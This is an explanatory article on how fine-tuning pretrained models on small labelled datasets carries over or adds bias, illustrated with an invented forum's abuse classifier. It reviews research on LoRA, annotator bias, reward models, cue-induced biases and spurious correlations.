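# How fine-tuning large pretrained models on small annotated datasets introduces bias

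## What fine-tuning on a small dataset is, and what counts as bias

Fine-tuning means training an existing machine-learning model further on a smaller dataset, for a particular task or behaviour. Very few organisations can afford to train a large language model from scratch, but many can collect a few hundred to a few thousand examples, pay a handful of people to label them, and fine-tune somebody else's model. The people who label, rank or write the examples are called annotators, though another model sometimes does this work. Annotators follow labelling guidelines, which are the definitions, rules and sample answers that their employer gives them.

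Inherited bias is bias that a fine-tuned model keeps from the pretrained model it started from. Added bias comes from the new data, the labels or the training run. The two look alike in the model's outputs, and the developers of most pretrained models publish too little about those models to make the biases easy to tell apart.

The running example is an invented online forum. The forum downloads an open-weight model (one whose maker publishes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts) and fine-tunes it to flag abusive comments. The training set is 2,000 comments, split among five annotators so that only one person labels each comment as abusive or acceptable. One annotator labels 800 comments (40%), and the other four label 300 each. Some of the comments are in a minority dialect.

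### From pretraining to a fine-tuned model

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the developers adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes the usual next step, in which developers train the model again on more specific datasets for tasks such as answering questions or judging sentiment. Here, "base model" means the model just before the fine-tuning in question, even if it has already been tuned to follow instructions.

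According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, leading models have more than a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens. The forum's whole dataset comes to only 100,000 tokens if a comment averages 50.

In full fine-tuning, training simply continues on the new data and every weight can move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices beside them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses

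W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are the added matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, calls LoRA the standard approach for fine-tuning large models.

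On small datasets, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning seems to matter little for accuracy. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, a task close to the forum's, with about 29,000 training examples. At conventional learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher. On the one model for which they chose both learning rates by the same search, the two methods performed equivalently.

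LoRA and full fine-tuning may leave a model with different biases even when they reach the same accuracy. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA keeps a model closer to its pretrained knowledge, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. This suggests that LoRA would preserve more inherited bias and take up less added bias, but that is an inference from how far the outputs shift, not a measurement of bias.

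LoRA is also large enough to learn a dataset's flaws. Thinking Machines calculates that the smallest possible version for an eight-billion-weight model still trains about 3 million numbers. The forum's 2,000 yes-or-no labels contain at most 2,000 bits of information, so LoRA has more than enough capacity to fit the mistaken labels along with the rest.

### Labels, demonstrations and preferences

The forum's annotators label each text with a category from a fixed list. Developers can either add a classification head, which is a new output layer that gives each category a score, or train the model to write the category as a word. Alderete and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the two. With either method, the label "abusive" does not record which word decided the matter or how sure the annotator was.

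Written demonstrations pair a prompt with a good answer, and the model learns to imitate the answers, including their tone, length and assumptions. Such answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like politeness there may be no single correct one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore say in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

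Comparisons of this kind are preference data. In one example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset, a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, presumably because it was right, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the data record only the choice.

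Developers usually turn such choices into a reward model, a model trained on people's choices between answers and used to score the outputs of another model. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the standard assumption is that

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with a lead of one point it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

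A single scoring function r cannot satisfy two annotators who consistently want opposite things. The fitted scores will be closer to the preferences of whichever annotator supplied more comparisons.

### Why the base model is opaque

The forum can inspect every weight in the model it downloaded without knowing what text the model was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 possible disclosures about their flagship models. On the five disclosures about properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages, the companies averaged 15%, and eight disclosed none. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30 out of 100 overall, below the average of about 41 for all 13 companies. IBM also publishes its weights but scored 95, so how much a company discloses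 is largely its own choice.

Earlier tuning is also hard to see, because only about half the companies disclosed their model's training stages. Training now involves more stages than just pretraining and fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between the two, and notes that its data often include instructions and answers. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists several leading coding models with a midtraining stage of hundreds of billions of tokens. A model that its maker labels "base" may therefore already have been trained on many answers that someone considered proper.

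An organisation that uses a model hosted on a provider's computers has the further problem that the model may change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update weights, safety policies and serving software behind an unchanged address. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 such addresses for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its first output token. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 addresses. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new software or hardware, and the two providers that replied to questions would not give details. Even so, a bias test run on a hosted model in March may not describe the model being served in June, a problem the forum avoids by keeping its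 own copy.

Starting from a base model trained to be fair does not guarantee a fair fine-tuned model either. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, trained a small network on income records with a fairness constraint and then fine-tuned it on more records from the same source. Its internal representations of men and women still formed two visible groups. They concluded that fine-tuning can introduce bias, but their plot shows the network only after fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the separation was there before. Inherited bias is also hard to distinguish from added bias in much larger models.

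### Three meanings of bias

People use the word "bias" for at least three things in this setting, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Systematic labelling error is a tendency to get labels wrong in the same direction. The term assumes that a right answer exists, such as the label a careful reader who knows the dialect would give under the guidelines. If the forum's busiest annotator mistakes a friendly dialect word for an insult and marks it as abuse every time, that is systematic error. It is also annotator bias, a broader term for any regular pattern in the data that comes from who produced the data and not from the task. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, cite hate-speech research in which annotators made more mistakes on posts by Black authors because the annotators did not consider the authors' background and norms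 of speech.

Unequal error rates between groups are a property of the finished model. Shah and colleagues call this error disparity and stress that it depends on the application, so the same model may be biased on one forum and not on another. Faulty labels can cause it, and so can a correctly labeled sample that contains very little dialect.

A model can favour some people's values even on questions with no agreed right answer. Reasonable people disagree about whether a sarcastic remark about a religion is abusive, for example, and the forum's model will tend to answer as its five annotators did. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) mentions a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists labelled offensive tweets differently from crowd workers, and one cannot simply call either group mistaken. *NLPositionality* (2023) uses the term "design biases" for cases where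 design choices, including whom to ask for labels, make a system work better for some populations than for others.

These kinds of bias can occur separately. An annotator who is too strict with everybody makes systematic errors without creating a gap between groups. A model can have identical error rates for both dialects and still favor one, because its errors are counted against annotators' labels, which may themselves be biased.

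### Error rates and agreement

For a classifier, unequal errors have a precise definition. Call an abusive comment a positive case and an acceptable one a negative case. Then

true positive rate (TPR) = abusive comments flagged / all abusive comments

false positive rate (FPR) = acceptable comments flagged / all acceptable comments

For two groups, here the writers of the minority dialect and everyone else, the gaps are

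TPR gap = | TPR(minority) − TPR(others) |

FPR gap = | FPR(minority) − FPR(others) |

If the classifier flags 18% of the acceptable comments in the dialect and 6% of the other acceptable comments, the false positive rate gap is 12 percentage points. Zhang and Zhou add the two gaps together to measure departure from "equalized odds". They also use demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that gets a positive result, correct or not. Demographic parity is a poor measure for a forum, because if one group wrote more abuse, flagging both groups at the same rate would require mistakes.

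A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still flag too many harmless inputs. Alderete and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers beat a larger model that was given only instructions when the test prompts resembled the training data. But on harmless prompts that looked harmful, the fine-tuned classifiers flagged 27% to 66% as unsafe, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%.

All these rates treat the test labels as the truth, so it matters whether annotators agree with one another. James (2026) describes the usual measures of agreement in *Counting on Consensus*. Cohen's kappa, κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), compares how often two annotators agree (Pₒ) with how often they would agree by chance (Pₑ). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, makes a similar correction using observed disagreement (Dₒ) and expected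 disagreement (Dₑ), and it allows any number of annotators and missing labels. The forum can't calculate either measure, because no two annotators saw the same comment. Even a high value would not rule out bias, because annotators may agree only because they share a misunderstanding.

### Bias and random variation

Two versions of the forum's classifier trained on the same labels will differ somewhat, because the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights are random. The random seed is the number that determines both. Its effect can be large on small datasets. Alderete and colleagues cite experiments in which changing only the seed gave BERT-Large, an older language model, scores with standard deviations of 6 to 10 points on small benchmark tasks. They also cite a simulation in which comparisons based on one training run per method showed a false improvement about one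 time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. Annotators' mistakes and chance differences in which comments were sampled add more noise.

Bias, unlike random variation, does not average out over repetitions, so whether an error counts as bias depends on what is repeated. If each run uses a new seed but the same labels, the busiest annotator's misreading of a dialect word will affect every run. The error would mostly average out if each run used a new set of annotators. For the model the forum uses, the misreading is a bias, even if that annotator was chosen by chance.

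### Where bias can enter

Shah and colleagues trace bias to the labels, the sample, the pretrained representation of language, and the fitting of the model, which can exaggerate a small difference in the data. Hovy and Prabhumoye, whose account *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) summarises, add the design of the research as a whole. In a fine-tuning project the openings come in this order:

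| Step | How bias can enter | What it could look like on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the base model | Associations from pretraining or earlier tuning carry over | The model already links the dialect with hostility |
| Selecting examples | The sample differs from what the model will meet in use | Most of the dialect comments in the sample are abusive |
| Choosing annotators | The habits and values of a few people decide the labels | One person supplies 40% of the labels |
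| Writing guidelines and designing the labelling screen | Definitions, wording or layout push answers one way | No rule covers dialect words that outsiders misread |
| Training | The model exaggerates a pattern, or relies on a spurious correlation (a link that holds only in the training data) | Dialect spelling becomes a sign of abuse |
| Testing | Test labels repeat the errors of the training labels, or an average hides a small group | Good overall accuracy conceals a false positive rate gap |
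| Use | The people or the language change | The forum opens a section where most users write in the dialect |

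## Choosing the base model and knowing what it brings

Suppose the model the forum downloads already associates the minority dialect with hostility. If fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled comments can overwrite that association, the forum can pick the most accurate model and focus on the labels. Otherwise, the choice of base model determines part of the classifier's bias before anyone labels a comment.

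*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) named the "bias transfer hypothesis", the theory that social biases learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a particular task after fine-tuning. In some tests of the hypothesis, the fine-tuning data explain nearly all of the bias, while in others the base model explains most of it. These tests measured different things with very different amounts of data, and few used as little as the forum has.

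### Bias that the fine-tuning data also contain

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on two large datasets. The first held over 400,000 online biographies, which the classifier had to sort into 28 occupations. The biographies had no pronouns, so the classifier could infer gender only from words like "mother". The second held just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each labelled by annotators as toxic or not. This second task is close to the forum's, but with about 65 times the data.

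For the biographies, they measured the base model's bias by how strongly it linked "she" and "he" with each occupation. For the finished classifier they used the ratio

TPR ratio = TPR(she/her biographies) / TPR(he/him biographies)

A ratio below 1 for surgeons means the classifier recognises surgeons less often when their biographies originally said "she". For the comments, the researchers had RoBERTa complete sentences about, for example, a gay or Muslim person and measured how negative the completions were. They compared these scores with how often the finished classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments mentioning the same groups.

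They then altered the base model before fine-tuning to see whether the finished classifier would also change. They added random noise to its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), applied a debiasing algorithm to them, and in some runs replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones. In the biographies task, the bias hardly changed. Classifiers without pretraining had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations as pretrained ones, with a correlation of 0.93. However strongly the researchers applied the debiasing algorithm, the classifier remained 1.3 times more likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography than from a "she" biography. In the toxicity task, adding noise or removing pretraining modestly lowered the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

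A regression pointed to the fine-tuning data instead. In simplified form it was

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × base-model bias + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + controls

A 10% increase in the share of she/her biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% higher true positive rate (TPR) ratio. Lowering the base model's bias by as much as the debiasing algorithm had lowered it for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio. The base model mattered more in the toxicity task, where a rise of one standard deviation in its negativity was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group.

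Equalising the share of she/her biographies within each occupation didn't help, despite the share's apparent importance. After Steed and colleagues rebalanced the pronouns this way, the classifier's biases still correlated at 0.94 with the earlier ones. They point out that resampling changes how often words occur but leaves the sentences around them unchanged.

A pretrained model can also supply a link that the new data lack. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, then fine-tuned RoBERTa both with its pretrained weights and with random ones. This table gives the correlation between each classifier's biases and those of the ordinary classifier:

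| Starting weights | Identity terms left in the comments | All mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappears only when both sources are removed. Altering the base model made little difference in these experiments because the models learned much the same prejudices from the comments, so the result is weak evidence that a base model's biases are harmless. The pretrained classifier even marked the single word "gay" as toxic. The 0.64 figure calls for some caution because the comment classifiers without pretraining were only 67% accurate, compared with 94% for those with pretraining.

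### How much data it takes to overwrite a bias

The study closest to the forum's scale is in image recognition. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) built a deliberately biased base model by training a network to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. For comparison, they trained three control models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They fine-tuned each model on 1,024 photographs to detect one of 11 other attributes, then measured the gap in false positive rates between women and men.

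For seven of the attributes, the gender model led to no more bias than the controls did. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), some of its bias carried over. Bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly linked to gender in the new photographs, and when it was harder to see than gender. Both conditions could easily apply to the forum, because most of the dialect comments in its sample may be abusive, and dialect spelling is much easier to detect than a veiled insult.

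Wang and Russakovsky also varied the number of photographs from 16 to about 130,000. The gap between the gender model and a control closed at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. These thresholds are rough, since earrings were still among the four affected attributes at 1,024 photographs in the earlier comparison, which chose its control model differently. The forum's 2,000 comments would fall between the two thresholds, but figures for one type of image network can't be assumed to hold for text.

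Changing the mix of fine-tuning examples worked much better for Wang and Russakovsky than for Steed and colleagues. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the faces with eye bags. Wang and Russakovsky raised that share to 30% in the training photographs, left the test photographs unchanged, and fine-tuned MoCo, a widely used base model. The gap in false positive rates fell from 46 to 27 percentage points, while the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap fell to 5 points and the AUC dropped slightly to 0.85.

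Collecting new photographs costs money, so they also tried giving more weight to the ones they had, which helped less. Moving the effective share from 20% to 30% cut the gap from 45 points to 34, and moving it to 40% cut it to 17. With only 128 photographs, reducing the gap took larger changes to the mix.

A base model's training data may also include too few examples of some kinds. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from homes and countries with a wide range of incomes. They compared a base model trained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries, with one trained on a more geographically diverse collection. They fine-tuned each on 128 photographs, 10% of them from Dollar Street. The ImageNet model then recognised 8.4% of the Dollar Street objects, and the other model 13.1%. Doubling the Dollar Street share to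 20%, from about 13 photographs to 26, raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%, a larger gain than switching to the more diverse base model had given.

A small dataset can therefore correct an inherited bias if it includes relevant examples, at least for simple visual categories. To choose those examples, however, the developer must first know about the bias.

### Cues that never appear in the fine-tuning data

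Suppose the base model associates a particular dialect greeting with hostility, and the greeting appears in none of the forum's 2,000 labeled comments. Then no label in the fine-tuning data corrects that association.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a linear classifier, which computes a score wᵀx from an input x and weights w. Each training step changes w by a multiple of some training example xᵢ. Let v be a direction orthogonal to every training example (vᵀxᵢ = 0). Then no training step changes vᵀw, so the classifier stays exactly as sensitive to v as it was before training. Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. A deep network doesn't follow this rule exactly, because different inputs share its weights.

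Their experiments with deep networks gave similar results. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, pretrained a model on them, and fine-tuned it on other datasets with no yellow squares. When they put the square on a test picture, the fine-tuned model was more likely to misclassify it than a model without the planted bias. They also pretrained a model to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. After fine-tuning on photographs without people, the model was still more likely to predict "dog" when a person was present.

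Ordinary base models had similar biases without any tampering. Adding a yellow circle to an image makes a standard ImageNet model more likely to predict "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a small dataset with no tennis ball category, and the circle still skewed its predictions. The circle had no such effect on a model trained only on CIFAR-10.

Wang and Russakovsky are partly right to suggest that Salman and colleagues found such persistent bias because they froze all but the last layer of the network. Salman and colleagues also ran their planted-square experiment with every layer trained, and the bias still carried over, though less strongly. The difference mattered more when they tried to correct the bias by scattering yellow squares at random over the fine-tuning pictures, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias only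 when they trained all the layers.

So freezing layers makes an inherited bias harder to correct, but even a model with every layer trained still depends somewhat on cues absent from the new data. Neither team tested LoRA, which can still change what many layers compute.

### Cross-tuning generative models

Text-generating models have many tendencies that their fine-tuning data hardly affect. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, which are departures from rational judgement like those psychologists find in people. In anchoring, for example, a model may recommend spending a larger share of a budget if the question first asks whether it plans to spend more than 74%. They scored each bias by comparing the model's answers with and without the irrelevant element, such as the question about 74%, and scaling the difference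 to between −1 and 1.

Researchers invented cross-tuning to find out where a fine-tuned model's biases come from. They fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, to see whether a bias follows the model or the data. They used about 350,000 examples from each dataset. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which gave 12 fine-tuned models, to separate real differences from the variation between seeds.

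Each model then had a list of 32 scores. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the lists by base model, then by dataset, and checked which grouping fitted better. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For a single model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b is the average distance to models in the other group. An average near 1 means tight, separate groups, and an average near 0 means that the groups overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014.

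The base model clearly mattered more, but 0.104 is a low score, so even models from the same base differed a lot. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, and the experiment can't show which of these was responsible. The main result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, without LoRA, on two shared datasets.

Testing a base model before fine-tuning may not reveal the biases it brings. One example is belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds plausible. On valid arguments, the untuned OLMo scored 0.04 and the untuned T5 −0.03, so neither seemed biased. After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most of the models still moved in the direction typical of their base, so the base models apparently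 differed in a way that showed only after fine-tuning.

Social stereotypes are easier to see early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 versions of models saved during training. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotyped sentences over their opposites rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through all the later stages, including instruction tuning. Particular stereotypes did change, however, and after the later tuning the preference for stereotypes about professions was 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

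### Values in reward models

Reward models should be a hard test of the bias transfer hypothesis, because developers train them specifically to reproduce human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of reward models on identical data with identical settings. One model in each pair started from Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Gemma 2 2B, both already tuned to follow instructions. The researchers then had the reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

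Reward models built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than those built on Gemma did. The Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in ten leading public reward models, and in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any instruction tuning.

More preference data narrowed the gap, but slowly. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Across training sets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to mostly close the gap. A third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and about 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others. A gap also remained between public Llama and Gemma reward models trained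 on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their developers had used a method that deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and an answer such as "love" isn't wrong, so bias here means favouring some people's values over others'. But an organisation that collects 2,000 comparisons from its own annotators has less than a sixth as many as the smallest dataset in these experiments. Its reward model will probably keep many of the base model's preferences on questions the annotators never considered.

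### Small datasets can bring out hidden tendencies

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how often language models abandon a correct answer because of a misleading hint. They gave models multiple-choice questions and added sentences like "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong. Then they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none containing a hint.

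After this, the model followed wrong hints in chat format at least as often as a version that other developers had fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Gupta and colleagues traced most of the effect to eight attention heads, the parts of the model that control which earlier text it draws on. They had identified these heads in Meta's tuned version of the model. Resetting them reversed 54% to 73% of the switches to a wrong answer. The 200 examples couldn't have taught the model to follow hints, so the bias counts as inherited even though it appeared in chat only after fine-tuning.

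*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that base models almost never follow such hints, and that tuning makes the related internal signal three to five times stronger. The prompts may explain the difference, since that study gave the base and tuned models identical ones. Gupta and colleagues found that four of six base models could barely answer questions correctly in chat format, so there were few correct answers for hints to change. In plain text, most base models followed hints often, and tuning significantly reduced how often they did so in four of the six.

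If a base model shows little bias when tested in chat format but a lot after fine-tuning, the tester may therefore blame the new data for bias the model already had. Later tuning still affects bias, though. Gupta and colleagues compared two tuned models built on the Llama 3.1 8B base. A wrong hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's version than in Tulu 3, which other developers tuned.

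### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

An organisation might hope to avoid some of these problems by giving a model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this with four instruction-tuned models and 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun. They measured how much more often a model connected an occupation with "he" than with "she", first using the model's probabilities for completing a sentence and then using its answers to multiple-choice prompts.

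The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher for every model. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher with 20 to 100 worked examples added to the prompt, even when the examples contradicted stereotypes.

A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but the size of the bias can still change. For example, a simple prompt reduced Llama 3 70B's average bias from 22% to 10%, but the correlation was still 0.94. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it would be surprising if it completely rearranged the biases. Still, the result means that an organisation can't ignore a base model's biases just because it only plans to prompt the model.

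### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | What the researchers trained | Fine-tuning data | What they measured | What mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | Text classifiers | Over 400,000 biographies; nearly 130,000 comments | Errors on the task itself | The data |
| Wang and Russakovsky | Image classifiers | Mostly 128 to 5,000 images | Errors on the task itself | The base model for some attributes, until the data corrected it |
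| Salman and colleagues | Image classifiers | Several standard datasets | Reactions to cues mostly missing from the new data | The base model |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Generative models | About 350,000 examples | 32 cognitive biases | The base model |
| Christian and colleagues | Reward models | 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons | Preferences between values | The base model, up to about 100,000 comparisons or more |
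| Gupta and colleagues | A generative model | About 200 examples | Following wrong hints | The base model, once tuning had activated the tendency |

Dataset size explains part of the disagreement. If a dialect word appears in one comment in a thousand, a dataset of 130,000 comments contains it about 130 times, and the forum's dataset contains it twice. The labels on those two comments could both be wrong, or could have too little influence to change what the model already associates with the word. The conclusion that the fine-tuning data dominate comes from datasets with hundreds of thousands of items, and it may not hold for a dataset of 1,000.

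But Itzhak and colleagues also used hundreds of thousands of examples, and their base models still mattered more. The results probably differ because of what each study measured. Every biography in the Steed experiments gave the classifier information about how people in an occupation describe themselves, which was where the researchers looked for bias. A general instruction dataset contains little that bears on anchoring or belief bias. Fine-tuning seems to overwrite a base model's tendencies mainly where the new examples are relevant to them, and to leave the rest mostly unchanged. No experiment has yet tested this directly by varying both the amount of data and its relevance for the same bias in the same model.

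Studies also measure bias transfer in different ways. Sivakumar and colleagues note that many earlier studies used one measure of bias before fine-tuning and an unrelated one afterwards, so a low correlation could mean either that the bias had gone or that the measures did not match. Most of those studies also used older models like RoBERTa, which fill in missing words and are much smaller than current generative models.

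The forum's labels will probably determine how the classifier treats common kinds of abuse, which appear in hundreds of the forum's examples. The base model will likely have more influence on how it handles rare dialect words, groups that the sample hardly mentions, and insults too subtle to learn from 2,000 examples.

### What to check before choosing

The candidate base models should come from at least two families, because choosing a larger model from the same family may not reduce a bias. When Christian and colleagues compared Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of many sizes, the preference for "freedom" or "love" depended on the family in all 21 pairings, and it generally grew with size.

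Published bias scores are a poor guide to how a model will behave on a particular task. They often combine many kinds of bias, which can hide large differences between models in one kind. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Overall scores on one benchmark differed by at most 4 percentage points, but scores for bias about physical appearance differed by up to 19. Even a full description of the pretraining data would not be enough to predict a model's bias. When developers left Reddit out of the pretraining data for one set of models, bias about race went up on one benchmark and down on another.

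A short trial is more informative. The forum could fine-tune each candidate on the same few hundred comments and compare the false positive rates on comments in the dialect. Because the data are the same, any large and repeatable difference between the candidates comes from the base models. The trial also reveals tendencies that don't show before fine-tuning. A full cross-tuning test would also need a second dataset.

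The trial should include cues that the training comments lack. The forum could take harmless comments, add dialect greetings or the names of religious and ethnic groups, and see whether the scores rise. If a word sharply raises one candidate's scores, the forum can choose another model or collect more examples with that word. Anyone who also tests the untuned models should use plain text for those without chat training, because a chat prompt may show only that they can't answer.

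The forum should also find out what tuning a candidate model has already had, because two versions of one pretrained model can behave quite differently. If the maker doesn't disclose this, a trial is the only evidence available. The forum should record exactly which version it tested and fine-tune that one.

Some developers may offer a base model that they have already debiased, and there is evidence that this can help. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) proposes fine-tuning a model once with a penalty for bias and then passing it on for others to fine-tune. Steed and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce bias in later tasks. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a correction learned on the base versions of Llama and Mistral that also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. Its conclusion that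 models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased too goes too far. The classifiers that Steed and colleagues trained from random weights had no pretrained bias and still learned bias from the data, so a debiased model needs the same trial as any other candidate.

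## Selecting the examples to be labelled

After choosing a base model, the forum has to decide which 2,000 of its comments the annotators will label. A poor selection can add bias even if every label is right.

Suppose 4% of the forum's comments are in the minority dialect, and 10% of comments are abusive, both in the dialect and outside it. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 200 abusive comments, so the forum samples from comments that users have reported, about half of which are abusive. But most users don't understand the dialect well, and they report a dialect comment only when it is unmistakably abusive. The sample contains 200 dialect comments, 150 of them abusive, and 1,800 other comments, 900 of them abusive. Dialect spelling predicts abuse in this sample but not on the forum, so the correlation is spurious.

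### Why training favours an easy cue

A very simple classifier is enough to show how such a link becomes a bias. It gives each cue a weight, adds up the weights of the cues in a comment, and converts the sum s into a probability of abuse, p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). At each training step, the weight of cue j changes in proportion to

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ

where yᵢ is 1 if comment i is abusive and 0 if it is acceptable, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the comment contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't.

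All the weights start at zero, so every comment starts with a probability of 0.5. For dialect spelling, the sum is 150 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 50. For a veiled insult that occurs in four comments, all abusive, the sum is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The first step therefore raises the weight of dialect spelling 25 times as much as that of the insult, although the insult is better evidence of abuse.

The easy cue then slows the learning of the better one. Once dialect spelling has brought the probability for dialect comments to 0.75, the error on each abusive dialect comment has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. If the four veiled insults are in the dialect, their total error drops from 2 to 1. The weight of dialect spelling stops growing because the errors on abusive and harmless dialect comments cancel out (150 × 0.25 = 50 × 0.75), but nothing pushes it back to zero. A harmless dialect comment with no other cues gets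 a 75% probability of abuse. Large neural networks build their own cues and don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but their training also reduces error, and a frequent, simple cue reduces it fastest.

The classic demonstration comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier reached 67% accuracy, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it reached 52% to 54%, compared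 with about 35%.

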